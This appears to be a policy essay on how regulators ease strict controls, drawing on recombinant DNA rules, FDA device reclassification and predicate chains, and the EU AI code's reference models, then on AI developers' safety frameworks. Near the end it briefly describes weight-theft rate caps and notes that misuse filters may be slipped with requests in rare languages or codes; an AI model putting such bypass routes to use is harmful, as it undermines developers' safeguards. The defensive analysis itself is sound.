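Few regulators under the chemicals laws started strict and eased their controls as evidence came in. The nearest example is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists paused some of this work in 1974 because they could not tell how dangerous it was, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict rules for the work in 1976. By 1982 the NIH had lifted most of those rules.

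### From a pause to graded controls

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into the bacterium *E. coli*, but postponed that step after a colleague pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. In July 1974, although nobody had yet been harmed, a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. It also asked them to put off experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange) or to other viruses.

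*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting that ended the pause. About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The experiments that might be hazardous were also the ones that could show whether the hazard was real. On the third evening, lawyers warned the participants about liability and outside regulators, which made them more eager to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including James Watson, opposed the final statement.

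The NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The basic level, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 and EK3 required strains that had been weakened further, and data on how well they survived.

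The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment its own combination of levels, based mostly on guesses about the hazard. They banned a few experiments, such as transferring genes for the most potent toxins or releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money, though most companies chose to comply.

### The evidence about K-12

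The NIH did not substantially relax its controls until December 1978. By then it had the conclusions of a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Much of their reasoning predated the meeting. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate there moved too fast for people to think it through. Some Falmouth participants later objected that the agreement covered only K-12 itself, not hardier bacteria that might pick up its new genes.

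In 1974 the biologist Roy Curtiss argued for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee wanted. But after working on weakened strains of K-12, he told the NIH in 1977 that the strain posed no danger.

A direct test came later, when Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into E. coli K-12. They gave mice the living bacteria by mouth and by injection, and none became infected with polyoma. Injections of some other recombinant material did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. Rowe also sat on the committee that advised the NIH on its rules, so he was not a disinterested party.

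The NIH was planning the polyoma experiment in 1976 and 1977, but the results came out only in 1979. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. In the preface to a later memoir, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, wrote that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Strict controls on an AI model could also make its risks harder to determine if they kept out the researchers who wanted to test it.

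### Who relaxed the rules, and why

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee recommended each change. The NIH director made the decisions until 1981, when the director of one of the NIH's institutes took over. At first, all 14 members of the committee were scientists. From the end of 1978 it had 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public health or the environment.

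The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for revising them. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this may have been a bigger problem than their initial strictness, because any proposed change could look like a violation. The 1978 revision took more than a year and filled 136 pages. It also let anyone propose an amendment, which the NIH had to publish at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. After that, the NIH changed the rules about every three months. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main steps:

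| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemptions for the least hazardous, a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more host organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, with advance review for certain experiments only |

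Scientists had strong reasons to want these changes, since high-containment laboratories were scarce and rivals abroad were moving ahead. The 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the universities' own biosafety committees. Companies wanted to manufacture insulin and other proteins, and Fredrickson was pleased that the committee's work with them had helped prevent delays. The NIH was also the main funder of the research it regulated. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but neither chamber voted on any of them.

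Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) treats the assessment of the risks as partly a political contest among corporations, scientists and other groups. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any specific rule. A campaign group, Science for the People, had objected to that idea in an open letter to the conference, which did not formally discuss it.

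Pressure to relax the rules did not always succeed. In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Pressure probably explains much of why the controls were relaxed so quickly, but the evidence better explains the order in which they were relaxed. K-12, the best-studied host, became exempt, while work with genes for the most potent toxins still needed NIH approval in 1982.

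By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. This does not prove that the NIH judged the evidence well, because if the organisms were harmless from the start, a committee that gave in to pressure would have had the same record. Walters estimates that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most.

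### Moving medical devices to lighter classes

The FDA generally requires only registration for low-risk Class I devices, such as tongue depressors. Makers of moderate-risk Class II devices must usually show that their devices are substantially equivalent to ones already on sale. Class III devices, which are high-risk or too poorly understood for lighter rules, generally need approval based on clinical evidence.

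The FDA puts markedly new devices in Class III because their risks are unknown, which works much like default high-risk treatment. Since 1997, manufacturers have been able to ask for a lower class immediately. In a survey of mostly young companies, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA moved whole device types to a lower class. The FDA moved twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. A larger group, including ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998.

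Rogers compared the change in each type with the change over the same years in types that did not move. One comparison group had similar figures for patents, injuries or other outcomes in the five years beforehand. Another treated similar ailments, and a third consisted of types that the FDA moved only later. The trends had been similar before the moves, which makes it more likely that the moves caused the later differences. These are the results against the first group, per device type:

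| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents a year | Up 11.6, from 8.3 | Up 10.4, from 16.5, but possibly by chance |
| New companies patenting each year | Up 6.4, from 3.9 | Up 5.4, from 7.5 |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down about 27% |
| Reported hospitalisations a year | Up 3.0, from 0.25 | Down 1.8, from 0.14 |
| Reported deaths a year | Up 0.9, from 0.08, but possibly by chance | Down 0.4, from 0.21, but possibly by chance |

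Small and inexperienced companies gained the most when the FDA moved medical devices from Class III to the less strict Class II. Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews submitted about 850% more devices after the change, compared with 50% more for the most experienced. Patents also rose most among the smallest companies. A strict default therefore protects companies that already know how to get through review.

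The price results are less reliable. Rogers reports that prices fell 32% after device types moved to Class I, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 27%. The estimate uses 15 device types that a language model matched to medical procedures. When human coders did the matching, the fall was about 13%. An earlier version, Rogers (2023), reported a 40% drop in prices after moves from Class III to Class II, using data from one university hospital system. The drop did not appear in a larger set of insurance claims, though those claims covered only three of the twelve device types.

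### Did patients become safer?

Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II led to about three more hospitalisations a year, for a type that previously had one every four years. The estimate is almost the same against all three comparison groups but statistically significant against only one, so Rogers concludes that severe events did not consistently increase. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) also reports that hospitalisations rose, while deaths and life-threatening events did not change. Hospitalisations may have risen because doctors used the devices on more patients, but Rogers could not check this because too few of the twelve types matched a particular procedure in the insurance data.

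The estimated fall in hospitalisations after moves to Class I, 1.8 a year, is larger than the starting rate of 0.14 because it is measured relative to a comparison group in which reports rose. Suppose hospitalisations rose from 0.14 to 2.67 a year in the comparison group but only to 0.90 among the devices that moved. The estimated effect would be a fall of about 1.8, or 66%, even though reports rose in both groups.

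*Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler's response to an earlier version of the study, explains why the starting figures are so low. The FDA's database began taking reports from hospitals, distributors and manufacturers at different dates between 1991 and 1996, close to the time when many devices moved to Class I. If the new reporting rules affected the two groups differently, part of the apparent improvement comes from the change in reporting.

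Rogers credits the improvement to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II devices some protection in court, which manufacturers lost when a device moved to Class I. A small company can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy, so a large company has more to lose. The chance of having at least one patent that emphasised safety rose by more than 150% among larger companies and by less among small ones. When the FDA moved more devices to Class I in 2015, after the legal protection had ended, safety did not change.

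The 2015 result also fits Fiedler's explanation, because the database had stopped adding new kinds of reporter by then. The difference between large and small companies is better evidence for the liability explanation. Rogers suggests making small companies carry liability insurance, much as AI Frontiers proposed for AI developers. The moves from Class III to Class II left most of the legal protection in place, and safety did not improve after them. A government that eased controls on an AI capability and also shielded developers from lawsuits would remove both incentives.

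### What stricter testing bought

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, asked whether extra testing of new products is worth the delay. They studied coronary stents (mesh tubes that hold open narrowed arteries) from 2004 to 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, which often meant a large randomised trial, while European certifiers checked only safety.

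European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, and American doctors had 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier. But manufacturers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved. The trials of FDA-approved stents were also 4.7 times larger.

Grennan and Town studied whether doctors learned anything useful from American stent trials by following sales in Europe, where doctors could use a stent while its American trial was still running. Stents in American trials and other stents started with similar uncertainty about their quality. Use of the stents in trials then increased and became steadier, as it would if doctors were learning how good they were. Use of the other stents did neither. European doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically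 recorded which stent each patient had received and how the patient did.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would be best, counting the benefits to patients, the losses from delay and the expense of trials. Europe would have done best with trials at least six months longer than it required, which would have raised the total benefit by 5% to 8%. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best level. If monitoring after sale could teach doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, the gain would be 19%.

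These figures apply to one product, and the model's estimate of a stent's value relies partly on doctors' choices. The figures do not conflict with Rogers's results, because Grennan and Town measured the value of testing individual new stents, while Rogers measured the effect of easing the rules for familiar types of device.

### Were the devices already known to be safe?

The FDA mostly relaxed controls on medical devices that already looked safe, which biases the evidence about the effects of relaxing them. In 1998 it moved Class II devices to the less strict Class I if they had no reported deaths in previous years and it understood what made them work safely. Any changes to the device also had to be unlikely to create a new type of device, and either easy for users to notice or unlikely to raise the risk. Daily-wear contact lenses left Class III, the strictest class, after about a decade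 of clinical evidence, while extended-wear lenses stayed there. Using devices that the FDA moved later as the comparison group removes some of the bias, but those devices also passed the FDA's scrutiny eventually. Fiedler doubts that the results for devices that left Class III would apply to those still in it.

A new AI capability has no such record. Rogers's results therefore support easing controls once people understand a product, but they provide little evidence about whether a new product should start without them. The stent study provides better evidence on this, and it supports substantial testing at the start.

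Rogers also estimated how old a device type had to be before moving it to a lower class stopped making it less safe. The estimates were about 30 years for moves from Class III and 63 for moves from Class II. Age matters only because it gives people time to learn how a product fails, and they can learn this much faster with a widely used AI model than with an implant. Controls on the hacking skill of Mythos Preview may therefore not need to last until 2056, as the 30-year figure would imply if applied literally. The exact ages also deserve little weight because the estimates come from a small number of device types.

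### What the successful relaxations had in common

Regulators learned most when people used the technology under controls and somebody recorded the results. Laboratories kept working with E. coli K-12 after 1976, and patients wore Class III contact lenses for years before the FDA moved the lenses to a lower class. Many patients received the stents sold only in Europe, but there were few records of the results. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over the stent makers because it can log every request, but the logs will not show what an attacker does with the answers.

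The NIH and the FDA also relaxed controls for narrow categories, such as one strain of bacteria or one kind of lens, and kept similar but riskier ones restricted. A filter that blocks only requests to write exploits would similarly restrict a risky use of an AI model and leave other uses open. Some protection remained after each change. Local biosafety committees kept reviewing certain experiments, Class II devices had to meet standards written for their type, and manufacturers of Class I devices could be taken to court.

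AI models would be harder to handle this way because they change quickly. The K-12 strain that the NIH exempted in 1981 descended from a sample taken from a patient in the 1920s, and biologists had studied it for decades. Developers replace AI models within months, and evidence about one model may not hold for its successor. A decision to ease controls would have to specify the level of capability the developer had tested, and the controls would have to return for any model that exceeded it.

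## How does the first relaxed case become a template?

Once a regulator eases the controls on one product, makers of similar products will ask for the same treatment. The first decision then becomes a template case, and later applicants rely on its evidence and conditions. American medical device law has a formal procedure for this.

### From the strictest class to a new type of device

A new kind of device falls automatically into Class III. Its maker can apply for full approval or file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to move the device to Class I or II. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker must recommend a class and explain why that class's controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective. The FDA aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions.

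If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and the maker may not sell it. The FDA can decline simply because the data are insufficient, so the maker bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. If the FDA grants the request, it also creates a new type of device. If it puts the device in Class II, it adds "special controls", requirements that every later device of the type must meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate, a marketed device to which a maker compares a new one.

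Later makers can use a cheaper route, premarket notification, or 510(k). They must show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, sometimes with clinical data. FDA (2021) explains in its rule on De Novo requests that the aim is to avoid spending agency and industry resources on full approvals for devices that lighter controls can make safe.

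Since 2010 the FDA has also voluntarily published summaries of the evidence behind De Novo decisions, partly to show makers of later devices what kinds of information they will need.

### The case of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment works best before patients notice symptoms. IDx-DR is an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy. It was the first device authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The device's maker filed its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later.

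The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, describes a trial with 900 diabetic adults at ten primary care sites. The people who photographed the patients' eyes had never done so before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients, and expert readers graded these without seeing the software's results. Both the software and the readers produced usable results for 819 participants.

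The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of these participants, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both results exceeded the required thresholds set before the trial, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true figure could be below the threshold. If all 35 participants without a completed expert grading had the disease, the sensitivity would fall to 80.7%. The device did detect everyone with the more severe grades of retinopathy. The FDA also reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch a case that the first one missed.

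The special controls require later makers to measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, report confidence intervals, and study how much the results vary with the camera and the person using it. Makers must also document the software, train its users and test whether the training works. They need a protocol that describes how large a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, a change of that size requires a new 510(k).

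The special controls do not include a minimum score. The 85% sensitivity threshold applied to IDx-DR's own trial, so a later device with 84% sensitivity would not automatically fail. The FDA would have to judge whether the later device was as safe and effective as its predicate.

The FDA cleared the first rival, Eyenuk's EyeArt, in August 2020. The special controls require clinical data on each device, so Eyenuk could not rely on IDx's trial alone and ran its own with about 900 people. It reported a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.0%. EyeArt missed a smaller share of cases than IDx-DR had in its trial but raised false alarms more often, though the two trials enrolled different patients. In November 2022 the FDA cleared a system from AEYE Health for the same disease and the same camera as IDx-DR. According to Innolitics, AEYE Health also had to show that novices could use its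 system.

The companies that followed IDx therefore still had to do most of the testing. They gained a lighter route to market and a list of what the FDA wanted, which IDx had had to work out with the agency.

### What it costs to go first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that pioneers in a new category of device spent 34% longer in the approval process than followers, or 7.2 months. This implies that a follower waited about 21 months and a pioneer about 28. Stern estimated that the delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to an earlier conference summary, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the data covered approvals from 1977 to 2007. The summary compared each pioneer with the first follower in its category.

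Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to technological novelty, so the time needed to understand a new technology explains little of the delay for first devices. For example, the FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator in 1983, and from 1998 it put some modified versions in a new category. The first devices in that category still took longer to approve, although the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for years.

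Published guidelines shortened the reviews. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reported the figures from a 2015 version of the study:

| Device | Fall in approval time after guidance |
|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 6.6 months |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 5.5 months |
| Catheter ablation devices | 4.9 months |
| Heart valves | 2.8 months |

These are only four kinds of device, and the FDA may publish guidance around when it has learned enough to work faster anyway. But together with the defibrillators, they suggest that much of the delay comes from deciding what evidence to ask for. A regulator can do some of that before the first application arrives.

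Small companies made up only 7% to 17% of pioneers in devices, compared with 36% to 55% in drugs, where earlier research had found an advantage to going first. This fits Rogers's evidence that small companies gain most from lighter rules.

Stern's results come from full approvals of high-risk devices, not De Novo grants. Under full approval, a follower must still file a complete application. After a De Novo grant, the follower can use the cheaper 510(k) route, so its advantage over the pioneer may be larger. But the pioneer's De Novo review is usually shorter than 28 months.

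### Letting someone else pay for the evidence

A company that expects a rival to get controls relaxed first has a reason to wait. Suppose two AI developers have models with the same restricted capability. Evidence that would persuade the regulator to relax the controls costs $10 million, and the decision would apply to both models. Lighter controls are worth $4 million a month to each developer. Waiting saves a developer the $10 million but costs it $4 million a month, so it pays to wait if the rival is likely to succeed within two and a half months. If each developer expects the other to succeed that soon, neither produces the evidence.

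One remedy is to share the cost, as companies that register the same chemical under REACH must do. If the second developer has to pay half, each pays $5 million regardless of who goes first, and neither saves money by waiting. Someone has to decide what the evidence was worth, though, and a developer may not want to reveal to a rival how it tests its models.

Another option is temporary exclusivity. For six years after approving a Class III device, the FDA may not use the maker's data to approve another company's device. In the AI example, three months would be enough, because a developer that waited would lose at least $12 million, more than the tests cost. But if that developer's model is equally safe, its customers go without the capability for three months for no safety reason. Open models can also match closed ones in about three months, so the exclusive period could last as long as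 a closed model's lead.

Public guidance is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks. It shortens everyone's review and does not keep safe products off the market, though it does not compensate the company whose application helped the regulator learn what to ask. With IDx-DR, the FDA published the requirements but left each later applicant to produce its own data, which limited free riding. Terms agreed with a single developer, like those for Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, help rivals only if those rivals can read the terms.

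Free riding would be worst for evidence about an entire capability. If a trial showed that chatbots of a certain ability give novices no meaningful help with dangerous biology, every developer with a similar model would benefit, including those who paid nothing. Governments therefore have good reason to fund such trials. Tests of one company's filters are less useful to its rivals, so the company has to pay for them if it wants wider access.

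### How small differences add up

A device's maker can usually choose the earlier device it is compared with, called the predicate, and that predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. If each device may be slightly worse than the one before, the standard can fall a long way without any single decision looking unreasonable. If a 5% loss is permitted at each step, quality can fall to 0.95ⁿ of the original after n steps, or about 60% after ten. If the regulator instead compares every device with the original, none can fall below 95% of its quality.

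| Follower | Lowest quality if compared with the last device | Lowest quality if compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95% | 95% |
| 5th | 77% | 95% |
| 10th | 60% | 95% |
| 20th | 36% | 95% |

The FDA formally requires a new device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, but tests are too imprecise to reliably detect a 5% loss in sensitivity. A device 5% less sensitive than IDx-DR would detect 83% of cases, which is well inside the confidence interval from IDx-DR's own trial. After ten such steps, the newest device would detect only 52%.

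The FDA would surely notice a sensitivity of 52%, since the special controls require every maker to report sensitivity. Drift is more likely where nobody measures the performance of each new product. Later products also don't have to be worse than the first. Competition can push quality up, and EyeArt was more sensitive in its trial than IDx-DR had been in its own.

Comparing every device with the original also has a drawback, because a device that matches an old original may be much worse than what patients can now get. In 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and that it wanted makers to use newer ones. Newer predicates raise the standard when products are improving but permit drift when products are not. A fixed minimum score prevents drift, and the regulator can raise it as products improve.

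### Hips and recalled predicates

The best-known case of a long chain is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in 2005 through the 510(k) route, without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

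The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Metal particles from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue in many patients. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for total hip replacements of this kind. The case shows that a long chain can bring a dangerous design to market, but not how often this happens. A trial might have revealed the problem, but only if it had lasted several years.

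Two larger studies appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023. Kadakia and colleagues examined devices with Class I recalls, the most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices with such predicates had roughly six times the risk of a Class I recall. Everhart and colleagues studied about 35,000 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 and also found more recalls among devices whose predicates had recall problems.

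A recall does not automatically disqualify a predicate. A maker may still compare its device with one that another company withdrew, unless the FDA or a court forced it off the market. Sometimes this is harmless, because the fault was in a single batch or the new device corrects it. The studies do not prove that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls, since a device and its predicate often come from the same company and share parts. They give more support to the idea that faults pass from one device to the next than to the idea that quality slowly declines over many steps.

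In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) process. Its main objection was that many chains lead back to devices sold before the device law of 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed for safety and effectiveness. Similarity to one of those devices was therefore little evidence that a new device was safe and effective. The committee did not say that the devices on the market were generally dangerous.

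The FDA kept the 510(k) route and changed it piece by piece. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to show that their device meets fixed performance criteria instead of comparing it directly with a predicate. In 2023 the agency published draft advice against choosing predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The advice is not binding, so the committee's objection can still be raised against the 510(k) route.

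The objection is weaker for chains that start with a De Novo grant, because the FDA examined the first device before anyone could copy it. A template case for AI should have the same advantage. A regulator could require a thorough evaluation of the first model with a new capability and reject any untested older model as the starting point.

### The European code's reference models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already lets companies use one AI model's assessment to reduce the work of assessing another. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. If a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model", the company may skip some of the assessment work. It has to make the comparison separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks or biological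 weapons.

To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

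The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, for example in safeguards, that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous. The company must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

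According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company whose model qualifies doesn't need the independent outside evaluators that the code otherwise requires for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It must still explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

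The first condition repeats the weakness that the Institute of Medicine found in the device law. A model from before July 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, much as a device from before 1976 can be a predicate. The damage is limited because such a model can be a reference only for new models that are no more capable, and the best models are now far more capable. A regulator would take a larger risk by grandfathering today's best models.

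### Can reference models form a chain?

Suppose a company's model B qualifies by comparison with A, and the company then wants to use B as the reference for C. The code does not clearly forbid this. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, and the code describes the steps that a model like B may skip as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. Read strictly, this rules B out because it skipped part of the assessment, but a looser reading would allow B because it completed everything the code required of it.

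If chains are possible, they would drift towards more capable, and therefore more dangerous, models. Suppose A solves 50 of 100 hacking exercises, and the company dismisses a 5% gain over the previous model as minor each time. The tenth model after A could solve 81. At each step, the company would have to argue only that the latest gain did not materially raise the risk, which is easier than defending the whole increase at once. Comparing every model with A instead would stop the drift at 52 exercises. A fixed baseline also catches a large jump split into small releases.

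METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might use the provision. Its imaginary company would run lighter evaluations to confirm that the new model remains within established bounds, but would keep watching for unexpected capabilities. The draft's conditions for a reference model closely follow the code's, so it also leaves open whether chains are allowed. A company could rule them out by promising to use only fully assessed models as references.

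There appears to be no public record of a company using the provision. As with rebuttals of the AI Act's presumptions, this tells us little, because companies send their justifications to the AI Office, not to the public. The code calls for published summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where they help to reduce risks, but it exempts "similarly safe or safer" models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes. The public may therefore learn least about the models for which companies use the provision. A published framework such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks but need not reveal how it classified each model.

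The FDA publishes the reasons for a De Novo decision, so rivals and critics can check whether the next device resembles the first. The AI Office could likewise publish each reference model, the models compared with it and their scores, while leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### When are two models alike enough?

Chemists who use read-across can compare the two molecules and explain why they should behave alike, but AI developers have no equally good measure of similarity. Two models with almost the same design can behave differently after different training, and two with the same score can fail on different tasks. Even for a task as narrow as reading retinal photographs, the FDA wanted clinical data on each product.

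How far evidence from one case applies to another depends on what the evidence is about. Some evidence mostly concerns the world outside the model. If novices fail to make a virus because they lack practical laboratory skills, that is relevant to any chatbot that gives similar advice, but not to a model that could watch through a camera and guide their hands, or operate the equipment itself.

Evidence that a model can't do something usually applies to weaker models too. If a model cannot break into a well-defended network, one that does worse on a broad range of hacking tasks probably can't either. This inference requires that both models were tested with the same tools and thinking time, and that the tests covered the dangerous skill itself. A model with a lower average score might still be better at the one step the first model failed.

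Evidence about safeguards carries over least well from one model to another. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to one model may let through requests that another model understands, such as those written in a rare language or a code. Refusal training can also work differently in each model. A developer should therefore test the safeguards again even when the new model is no more capable than the old one. These tests cost less than repeating a trial with human volunteers.

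Any of these comparisons is hard to make without inside knowledge of both models. The European code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but for another company's model it requires all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights, so a rival's closed model will rarely qualify. This reduces free riding, but it also lets the first company to get through an assessment reuse the result for its own later models while its rivals start from the beginning. An independent evaluator with access to both models could make the comparison without giving either company the other's secrets.

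## How have AI developers applied and eased strict controls?

AI developers have written voluntary rules that resemble default high-risk treatment. A company's safety framework names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for a model with those capabilities. The company also runs the tests and interprets the results, so it acts as both applicant and regulator.

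### Restrictions without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold, or that the company had "not yet determined" to be far enough below it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 that month, it did not know whether the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore applied its third safety level, ASL-3, for the first time.

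Anthropic met the burden for some models. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 alongside Opus 4.

ASL-3 added filters that block extended help with such weapons, a reward for outsiders who found ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One control caps how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the cap is ten megabytes a second, a thief needs more than two days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. The filters were narrow enough to have little effect on most customers. Anthropic did not design them to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

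In July 2025, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer on a user's behalf, as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could. According to Fortune (2025), the resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review.

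The test results were mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The agent also avoided a common mistake on a test about acquiring pathogens, but did about as well as o3 on other tests. A ten-question test is weak evidence of a large improvement. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without the High label, so the new label reflected greater caution as well as greater ability.

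The decision soon became a precedent for applying controls rather than easing them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month, it gave the same precautionary rating to the version that reasons before answering, citing ChatGPT agent. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, recommended the approach to other developers.

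### What the frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI prepares one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

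OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, argues that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic also did not specify a level of assurance when it announced Mythos Preview.

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the framework also lets OpenAI change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This has some logic, because restrictions prevent less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. But it lets the least careful developer influence everyone's standard. If a rival's model is only nearly as capable, or has few users, keeping the restrictions could still prevent most of the harm.

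In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite, because its models were reaching levels that it had mostly defined in 2023. It does not appear to have published the replacement by early December.

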